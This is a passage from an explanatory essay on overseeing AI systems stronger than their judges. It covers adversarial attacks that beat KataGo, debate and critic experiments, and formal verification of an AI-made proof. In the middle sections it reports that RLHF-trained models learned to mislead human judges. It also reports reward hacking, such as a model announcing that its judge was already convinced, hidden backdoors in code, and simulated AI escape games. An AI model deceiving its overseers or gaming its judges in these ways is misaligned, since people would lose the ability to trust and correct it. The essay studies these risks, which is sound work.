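| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Ring |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Ring |

The first defence was to continue Wu's own method for longer. He added more ring positions as online players found them, until a few tenths of a percent of the training games started from such positions. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training as the May network, but new attackers still beat it.

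One of them found a weakness that did not involve a ring. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating a board position made the recapture illegal. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, elongated ring.

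For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues simulated an arms race. They trained KataGo against the original attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. With even a little search, each new version usually beat the attackers that it and its predecessors had trained against.

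The final version was still vulnerable to new attackers. The attacker from the last round won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Another, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defended network. It won only 4% against a deeper search of 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection.

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu thought such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail for larger groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it matched the best human players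 when it searched deeply, and it won two of three games against professionals. A new attacker that used rings beat it in 78% of games.

The convolutional design is therefore not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is training by self-play. A program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely encounter a large ring under attack, and when it does, both sides will misjudge the ring in the same way. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

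### Why an explanation was easier to teach to people than to KataGo

The failed repairs are surprising because the people involved had most of what a repair requires. They could describe the fault, produce as many examples as they wanted, and find the right answer to each by playing it out.

The difficulty was getting the network to generalise. The attackers in the nine-round experiment varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and the variants no harder to defend against. But the network could learn to handle one version and still fail on the next. A novice told to "count the empty points around the ring" has a rule for every ring, while KataGo had to adjust its weights from examples and apparently learned something narrower.

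The passing weakness was easier to repair because Wang and colleagues could state the right behaviour exactly and enforce it outside the network. None of the three later defences used a fixed rule like this. A rule for rings would be harder to write, because many rings are safe and a program that defended them all would waste moves. It might still be possible to send ring positions to a separate program that calculates whether the ring can survive. Like the maximum dose on the hospital ward, this would limit the damage without improving the system's judgement.

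The tests were also demanding, because each attacker could consult the defended network without limit and practise against a copy that never changed, advantages an ordinary opponent lacks. The defences failed these tests, but they made attacks less reliable and forced attackers to use more computation. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97.3% of games against the unrepaired KataGo, while the best new ring attacker that Tseng and colleagues report at that level won 65% against the December 2023 network.

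Once the new attacking programs had demonstrated their attacks, a human expert could carry out several of them against the defended networks too.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. The researchers therefore suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a program could train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

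### Is KataGo still vulnerable?

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. The best evidence about networks from 2025 and 2026 is Morse's opinion. He told Lantz that the most obvious attacks no longer work, because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to misjudge, but that he is sure many other weaknesses exist.

His account is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the repair has succeeded. The original attack also no longer worked against a 2023 version of KataGo, but new attackers went on to beat that version and its successors. To find out whether the current networks are different, researchers would have to train a new attacker against one of them.

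Morse also describes how people help correct KataGo without such an attacker. Members of an online computer Go community look for positions that KataGo gets wrong, usually very complicated ones in which it misjudges whether a group can survive. The community welcomes these examples so that KataGo can train on them. People who could not beat KataGo in an even game can therefore help correct it, but they do so one position at a time, and the ring experiments show how narrowly the network may learn from each example.

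He also points out that the ring became famous partly because it is so easy to understand. KataGo's other weaknesses may not be as simple. A program might find a reliable way to beat KataGo that no person could explain or copy. People would then know that a fault existed but would struggle to describe the positions it affected.

### How Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but the conditions and his strategy suggest that he did not win by learning to exploit the program's weaknesses.

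Shin took Black in every game and started with two stones on the board, a handicap worth about 18 points. He had five hours of thinking time and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 299 |
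| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The details of the first game come from 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026), and those of the third from 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

Two stones are a large advantage at this level. At the start of the third game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99%, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That figure overstates the chances of a human player, who has to hold the lead against a much stronger opponent. Morse says that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins around 90% of its casual online games against professionals who start with two stones. But those players have only a minute per move and less reason than Shin had to take the game seriously.

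KataGo may also have played below its full strength. Its mode for handicap games makes it play more aggressively, on the assumption that its opponent cannot search as deeply, but Morse believes this mode was off or turned down. People who ran KataGo at home with more search than it had in the match found some different moves in the second game.

Shin did not use the ring attack. When Lantz asked whether that kind of weakness had contributed to the wins, Morse replied that it was "not at all part of how Shin Jinseo won". Morse thinks Shin could have tried the attack, but that nobody would have wanted to watch. It might not have helped, since Morse also thinks the obvious versions no longer work.

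Shin's plan was to protect his lead. In the second game, he chose one of the longest standard corner sequences, which filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had memorised the right moves, some of them from KataGo itself. KataGo later attacked hard in the middle of the board. Shin survived the fight, though he said he had thought for a time that he was losing. In the third game, he avoided major fights and concentrated on territory. He finished 11.5 points ahead, so KataGo had recovered only about seven points of his head start. Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those points deliberately to keep the position simple.

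Morse suggests that in the second game KataGo treated the corner sequence as difficult for Shin because it had no information that he had memorised it. If so, Shin was exploiting a gap in the program's model of him. But this is hard to reconcile with Morse's belief that the handicap mode was off. In normal play, KataGo's search models the opponent as playing like KataGo, so it would not have predicted that Shin would go wrong. A safer explanation is that the sequence helped because it used up space.

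Shin's beliefs about KataGo also hurt him in the first game. KataGo's first move was so unusual that he concluded the program would play to exploit him rather than choose the best moves. According to Morse's account of Shin's explanation, Shin then played too defensively, got into trouble, and started a fight in the centre that he could not win. If the handicap mode was indeed off, he had misread how the program chose its moves.

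KataGo could have lost both games to Shin without misjudging anything. It began each game far behind and could have chosen the best available move every time without catching up. A player who holds on to most of a large lead has shown that the gap in strength is smaller than the lead, but not that they noticed a wrong output. Shin told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, that he did not think he had beaten the AI and that games on even terms are still too hard for people. He said the main thing he gained was the conviction that he could narrow the gap.

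Shin's commentaries on his own world championship games are better evidence than the match that he can detect KataGo's errors. According to Morse, Shin sometimes names the move KataGo recommends, calls it an error and gives the move he thinks is correct. He may well be right, since he knows the program extremely well. Nobody seems to have checked these judgements systematically, so we don't know how many a much deeper search would confirm.

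### How much of the correction was human?

The ring attack supports an optimistic view of oversight. Pelrine could not have matched KataGo's judgement across a whole board, but could beat it consistently by exploiting one fault, which novices could also understand. If KataGo had been making decisions that mattered, people who knew about rings could have watched for them and stepped in, even though the program was far better than they were at the rest of the game.

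The less optimistic view is that people managed all this only after a program had found the fault for them. People had not found it through years of study and play. The search ran on many machines, which together did about as much computing as one graphics processor would do in 2,200 days. The attacks that defeated the later repairs also came from newly trained programs.

The second view fits the evidence about anticipating failures better, with some qualification. During a single match, and without any program's help, Lee Sedol found a move that AlphaGo handled badly. Online players found new ring positions once they knew what to look for. People also designed the search that found the ring, and the program they used was not even competent at Go. They needed computing power and unrestricted access to a copy of KataGo, but they didn't need to know in advance where it would fail.

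They also needed a reliable way to tell when KataGo had failed. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the attacker got a clear result to learn from after every game, however confident KataGo had been. A hospital searching for its dosing system's blind spots in the same way would need simulated patients accurate enough to show which doses do harm. Otherwise the search might only find faults in the simulation.

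## Can a weaker judge tell good advice from bad?

Kellin Pelrine could confirm that KataGo misjudged rings of stones by playing the attack and winning. Many overseers will have no such test and may have to rely on advice, such as a system's explanation of why its output is right or a second AI system's argument that it is wrong. They must then judge arguments about a subject that the advisers know better. If people can do this well, advice could make up for much of the understanding they lack.

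### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in December 2022 that judging an answer is usually easier than producing it. His essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defends a plan in which AI systems do much of the AI safety research and people evaluate the results. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

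Leike's example closest to his plan is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both may have missed the same flaw.

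Leike names exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Judging also gets harder when someone has designed the work to deceive. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden fault in another model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

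John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking work is hard in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI, because they don't know what to look for.

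In computer science, judging a program can be harder than writing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. A customer could reject every program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. This works when the customer knows they are unsure, but not when they mistakenly believe that a program will obviously stop.

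Leike and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Leike compares how hard it is to judge work with how hard it is to produce it, while Wentworth asks whether people can judge well enough to delegate safely. Reviewing a large program might take a tenth of the effort of writing it and still be too hard for the overseer. Leike is also considering people who have AI help and are judging systems about as clever as they are. An overseer of a superhuman system has to judge work that they could not have produced with any amount of effort.

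The two also expect different things as the gap in skill grows. Leike expects assisted judging to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do safety research about as well as people, but not indefinitely. If an AI system can't give evidence for its answer, he would discard the answer and accept the loss. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, but had not solved how to supervise models they can't understand. He also reported little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, despite months of work.

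Wentworth expects delegation to fail much earlier, since buyers already miss flaws in goods made by people no cleverer than they are. He still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI, but he doesn't expect it to be the usual result.

### Two chess games with lying advisers

In 2023, a small group of volunteers used chess to test whether a weaker judge can tell good advice from bad. A weak player faced a computer opponent and received advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the weak player to lose. The weak player didn't know which adviser was honest.

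*Deception Chess* describes the first game. The participants' ratings ranged from roughly 800–900 to 1500–1600, and Zane, the organiser and honest adviser, estimated the opponent's rating at 1200–1300. Alex, the player, won. Near the end, Adam, one of the two lying advisers, confessed. Alex then had to say which of the other two advisers was honest, and he gave a 70% probability that it was Aphyer, who was the other liar.

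The decisive advice came on move 21, when Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, the liar, also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a quieter move. When the group checked the game with an engine, they found that the worry was correct and that Zane's move could have lost the game. An honest adviser can still be wrong, so even a judge who knows whom to trust has to evaluate the advice.

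Alex mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers. He took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed, and he avoided risky positions even when the advisers recommended them. He found it much easier to compare the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself, which supports Leike's view. But his caution also made him turn down a sacrifice that Zane believed would lead to a simple win.

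Aphyer had planned to build trust by giving good advice and betray Alex later, but Alex's opponent collapsed before Aphyer had the chance. Alex's win therefore doesn't show that he could have resisted a well-timed lie.

Max, who was new to chess, played the second game. His advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and his opponent had an official rating of 1400, which was probably inflated. Max sometimes misread the notation, and so once played the wrong pawn move. On move 22, a dishonest adviser, Blake, told him to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was worried about running out of time and captured immediately. White's queen then took his queen, and he lost.

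White's next move captured the queen, so a single move was enough to show the error. Such errors should be the easiest for a weak judge to catch, but only if the judge has time to look. Afterwards, Max was sure that Blake had been lying, though this may have been hindsight. He had not realised that there were two liars. When told, he correctly named the other one with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he had judged his advisers correctly by the end, while the other player won despite misjudging his.

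Zane noticed that the wider skill gap seemed to help the liars. Max could follow lines of only one or two moves, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. An honest adviser and a liar can both cite a principle, and a novice can't tell which principle applies to the position.

Zane organised only two games, which can show that each result is possible but not how often to expect it. The games also differed in the player, the opponent and the size of the skill gap, and nobody measured how Alex or Max would have done without advice. If honest and dishonest advice together raised a player's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 90 games with advice and 90 without to detect the improvement reliably.

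### Questioning the advisers

Richard Willis tried a quicker version in November 2023. In *AI debate*, he posted two chess positions and wrote the arguments that an honest and a dishonest "AI" gave about which move to play. Three readers chose a move in the first position, and all of them picked the dishonest adviser's. Their self-reported ratings ranged from about 1450 to 2100, on different scales. Willis conceded that the two moves were close in strength and that the position was probably a poor choice.

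In the second position, readers could question both advisers. A reader rated about 1450 questioned them at length, judged the liar 75% likely to be trustworthy, and played the liar's move. An engine scored that move at −2 and the honest adviser's at +2, a difference of four pawns. The reader had asked several trap questions, but only about replies the reader already thought dangerous. The liar's move was refuted by a pawn capture that the liar had dismissed in its opening statement, and the reader never asked the honest adviser about that capture.

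Cross-examination helped this reader less than it might have, because the reader had to know which points to question. Willis's advisers answered only readers' questions and did not respond to each other. Cross-examination would probably work better if each adviser had to name the weakest point in the other's case.

### Using chess oracles as a test bed

Volunteers can supply only a few games and a modest gap in skill. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, had already proposed a version that could run millions of times. An oracle here is an AI system that can only send and receive messages. They suggested training four programs together or in parallel:

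- A player receives advice before each move.
- A friendly oracle wants the player to win.
- A deceptive oracle wants the player to lose.
- An opponent learns to play without taking any oracles into account.

At the start of each game, the player gets one of the oracles at random. The player is told the odds of getting each one, but not which one it has. Once the programs have been trained, people could take the player's place.

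The most useful result would be how likely it must be that the oracle is friendly before the player should listen. Suppose friendly advice raises the player's chance of winning by *g*, deceptive advice lowers it by *l*, and the oracle is friendly with probability *p*. The player should listen when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, so the threshold is *p* = *l*/(*g* + *l*). A threshold of 40% means that deceptive advice does two-thirds as much harm as friendly advice does good, and a threshold of 20% means it does a quarter as much. A player who is better at judging advice has a lower threshold because they reject more of the bad advice.

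Miller and colleagues point out that a player may follow advice without being able to judge it. A player who has no idea which of ten doors has a prize behind it should follow an oracle that has more than a one in ten chance of being friendly, because they have little to lose. An experiment on judging advice therefore has to avoid positions where the player is already almost certain to lose.

Miller and colleagues, who proposed the experiment but did not run it, also expect both oracles to need knowledge of human psychology. The deceptive one must find moves that look good and fail later. The friendly one may have to pass over the best move for one whose strength the player can see, because strong moves often look strange. The player would then lose some of the benefit of superhuman advice even with an honest adviser.

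### Debate before weaker judges

Language models have since made a similar experiment much easier to run. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model picks the winner. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

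Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which debaters argued about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But the judges were weaker mainly because they lacked the text, which the debaters could quote. A good quotation could therefore settle a question for a judge who was quite capable of understanding the story.

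Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested tasks without a hidden text in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. Such tasks are closer to the superhuman case, where an overseer may have all the relevant facts and still not understand them. Debate generally beat consultancy, but without hidden information it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

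Newer results are mixed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always right, and found no overall benefit from the simple forms of help they tested. In one of their two studies, though, showing arguments for both answers improved people's accuracy on questions that the model got wrong. They also reanalysed data from more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

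*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed recent tests with people. Non-experts chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life". They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

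After debate, the number of correct answers from 92 people rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), while accuracy with consultancy stayed at about 50%. If the people in the debate group had forgotten their beliefs and guessed, they would have got about 46 right on average, and 53 or more about 9% of the time, so their improvement is weak evidence that judges can beat chance. A separate group of 127 people gives better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read debates, and a group discussion afterwards did not raise it further.

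People's confidence after the debate also helped predict whether they were right. When they rated it at 85 or more out of 100, they were right about 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence. An overseer could act on the high-confidence judgements and send the rest to a slower check.

Debate did not help AI judges as reliably as it helped people. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models started with more accurate answers than the people did, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. Panels of identical AI judges also tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right.

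*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reported that debate helps a weak judge score a stronger model's answers. But the best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened stronger judges' results by about 3%. A weak judge may find an agreed chain of steps easier to follow than two sophisticated arguments. But the advisers' agreement protects the judge only if they don't make the same mistake or aim for the same wrong answer.

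### Training a system to convince its judge

The debates above mostly tested models that were already trained. If developers also train a model on the judge's decisions, it can learn what persuades that judge. This is one of the main objections to Leike's plan. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting research because it looks promising to human reviewers also rewards research that fools them.

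Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

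These figures show the danger in Christiano's informed oversight problem, although the models didn't have to intend to deceive anyone. But the people had little time to check, and would probably have caught more errors with more time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In the simplest version, one model answered and an AI judge scored the answer. In the others, a second model criticised the answer, and the first model could sometimes reply. With a deliberately weakened judge, accuracy was highest when there was both a criticism and a reply, and lowest when the first model answered alone. Without a critic, that model learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was already convinced.

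The weakened judge with three turns was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge with two, so an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

### What happens as the gap grows?

Leike and Wentworth both make claims about what happens as systems improve, but most experiments test only a few combinations of judge and adviser. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many pairs of language models. In each pair, one model acted as a Guard, whose role was to maintain oversight, and the other as a Houdini, whose role was to defeat it.

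They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If a Guard has rating *E*<sub>G</sub> and a Houdini has rating *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

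These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight game. Engels and colleagues compared them with each model's general rating, which is based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They assume that a model's game rating stays flat until it has enough general ability to play the game, then rises steadily, then levels off once the model plays as well as possible. An overseer with much less general ability than the Houdini can therefore still do well if the task favours overseers or if the Houdini gains little from extra general ability.

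In debates on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, perhaps because two equally strong debaters cancel each other out. In another game, one player, the Houdini, hid a fault in a program and another, the Guard, inspected the code. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot.

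Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and so on. Shorter steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. The table gives the estimates for the best number of stages when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

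| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The success rates fall further as the gap widens beyond 400 points.

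The exact figures deserve little weight. They extend straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 or earlier, in simple games where researchers had told the Houdinis to misbehave. The Guards were also AI models, not people. The more useful result is that the effect of a growing gap varied so much between tasks. This doesn't fit any general rule about whether judging is easy or hard, and it suggests that developers should choose tasks and checks in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system.

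### Do AI critics improve people's judgement?

A critic is an AI system that points out possible errors in an output. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a large program written by AI. People are poor at finding every bug in it, but if a critic points to a possible bug, they can more easily tell whether it is real.

Early results were promising. Leike's 2022 essay reports that an OpenAI critic model helped people find 50% more flaws than they did alone, though on a task that wasn't hard for people. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that a later critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they were not simply accepting its claims.

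To find out whether an assistant improves people's judgement or just gains their trust, researchers can measure their accuracy separately on cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. People who have become better at detecting errors should improve on both, while people who have only started to trust the assistant will improve where it is right and get worse where it is wrong.

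*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) made this comparison on 122 questions where confidence was low. Showing people an AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. People can't have been following the AI blindly, because their accuracy didn't fall where it was wrong, but the paper still treats the difference between the two gains as a sign of over-reliance. When people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers, both the difference and the benefit disappeared. Where the AI was right, their accuracy was about 8 points lower than that of people with no help.

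People can also ignore help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked the factual accuracy of statements the AI was unsure about. Debate between AI advisers made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because raters paid no attention to it. Ignoring the debate would have been reasonable, since the raters were right 69% of the time without help and the AI only 60%. With a superhuman adviser, the same habit would lead people to make avoidable mistakes.

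Legal work is a better example of people correcting a stronger system. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The AI assistant alone did better than unassisted people on every legal requirement. People who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes and did better than it did alone on most requirements. They sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted people got right, but the benefits of using the assistant outweighed these errors. Reviewers probably caught its mistakes because they could compare its recommendations with the documents.

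When no document can settle a question, people have to compare the AI's opinion with their own. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In 77% of cases, the experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating. They detected 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when the AI was right. Forming a judgement first may have protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using some good advice.

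A critic can also influence people by choosing what they look at. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated work after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique brought the scores closer together, but if it did, the agreement would be misleading, because people who all read the same critique are likely to miss whatever it leaves out.

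A critic seems more likely to help people detect errors, rather than only gain their trust, when they can easily check its claims. If it claims that a program crashes when someone enters zero, the overseer can enter zero and see. The critic shows the overseer where to look, and the overseer can reject a false alarm without understanding the rest of the program. Machine-checked proofs offer a similar independent test in mathematics. If the critic claims that a treatment will cause harm in ten years, the overseer may have to decide whether to believe it without being able to test it. That decision can be no more reliable than the overseer's reasons for trusting the critic.

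Researchers can also test whether people have learned anything they can use without the critic or debaters. Carro and colleagues came close to doing this when they showed people a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 58%, about the same as on the debated question, but the margin of error included the accuracy expected from guessing. People may have learned something about the topic, but the study was too small to tell.

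Critics must also make different mistakes from the system they check. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* commented that closely related models may share errors of judgement, in which case using one to check another adds little. KataGo had this problem in self-play, where both sides misjudged rings in the same way. If two capable systems agree, an overseer who can't check their claims independently has no reason to suspect that both are wrong.

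## What do people understand of AI results in mathematics and science?

Mathematicians can often verify an AI system's proof without trusting the system or any critic. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, and many of the solutions came with such a check. People could then be sure of theorems whose proofs nobody had yet understood.

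### What Lean checks

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each is so basic that a computer can verify it mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. A Lean proof begins with the statement of the theorem, and the proof itself comes after. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, so nobody has to follow the whole argument. People can split a large problem into pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct, as Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

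The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so someone still has to make sure that the statement and the definitions it relies on mean what they are supposed to mean.

The twin prime conjecture shows how this can go wrong. It states that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write it for Lean like this:

*For every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, with (p − q)² ≤ 4.*

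This looks right. Apart from 2, all primes are odd, so two different large primes differ by at least 2, and the last condition allows no more than 2. But suppose the writer has told Lean that *p* and *q* are natural numbers, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, because there is no negative natural number for it to return. So 101 − 211 is 0 instead of −110, and the pair passes the test. The "conjecture" is now easy to prove:

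1. Take any number *n*.
2. There are infinitely many primes, so choose two that are larger than *n*.
3. Call the smaller one *p* and the larger one *q*.
4. Then *p* − *q* is 0, and its square is at most 4.

Every step is valid, and Lean would accept the proof. But it shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid knew.

A slip can also make a statement too strong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the writer omits the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI system could return a valid disproof of the misstated theorem. The counterexample makes this mistake easy to notice. The mistake about twin primes is harder to catch because it produces the result people hoped for. To spot it, a person has to read the statement and know how Lean subtracts.

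### Seventeen million lines of proof

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the zeros of this function, apart from a well-understood series, have real part 1/2. The release consisted of source code for Lean, without a paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026).

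Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would take more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said he would bet that most of those pages are unnecessary.

A day after the release, people who maintain and use Lean declared that they had full confidence in the proof. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons:

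- The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
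- The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded many of these checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied on only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Using several checkers guards against a bug in Lean itself, because a false proof that exploited the bug would have to pass the other checkers too. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same family of models that had helped produce the proof. This matters much less than if he had asked Claude for its opinion, because anyone can run the same programs and compare the results.

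Only the first of the four reasons depends on mathematical judgement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the part that people must read at just over twenty lines. One of them, about the zeta function, comes from Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording. Others were new and concerned related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Their wording matters a great deal because some of these functions have a column of zeros where the real part is exactly 0, and the statement would be false if it didn't exclude those zeros by requiring the real part to be greater than 0.

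So people still had to find errors, but in about twenty lines instead of 17 million. This is probably an improvement, since people miss many errors when they read long proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous result that no single person had fully understood, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, and the theorem was still right.

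### When there are hundreds of statements to read

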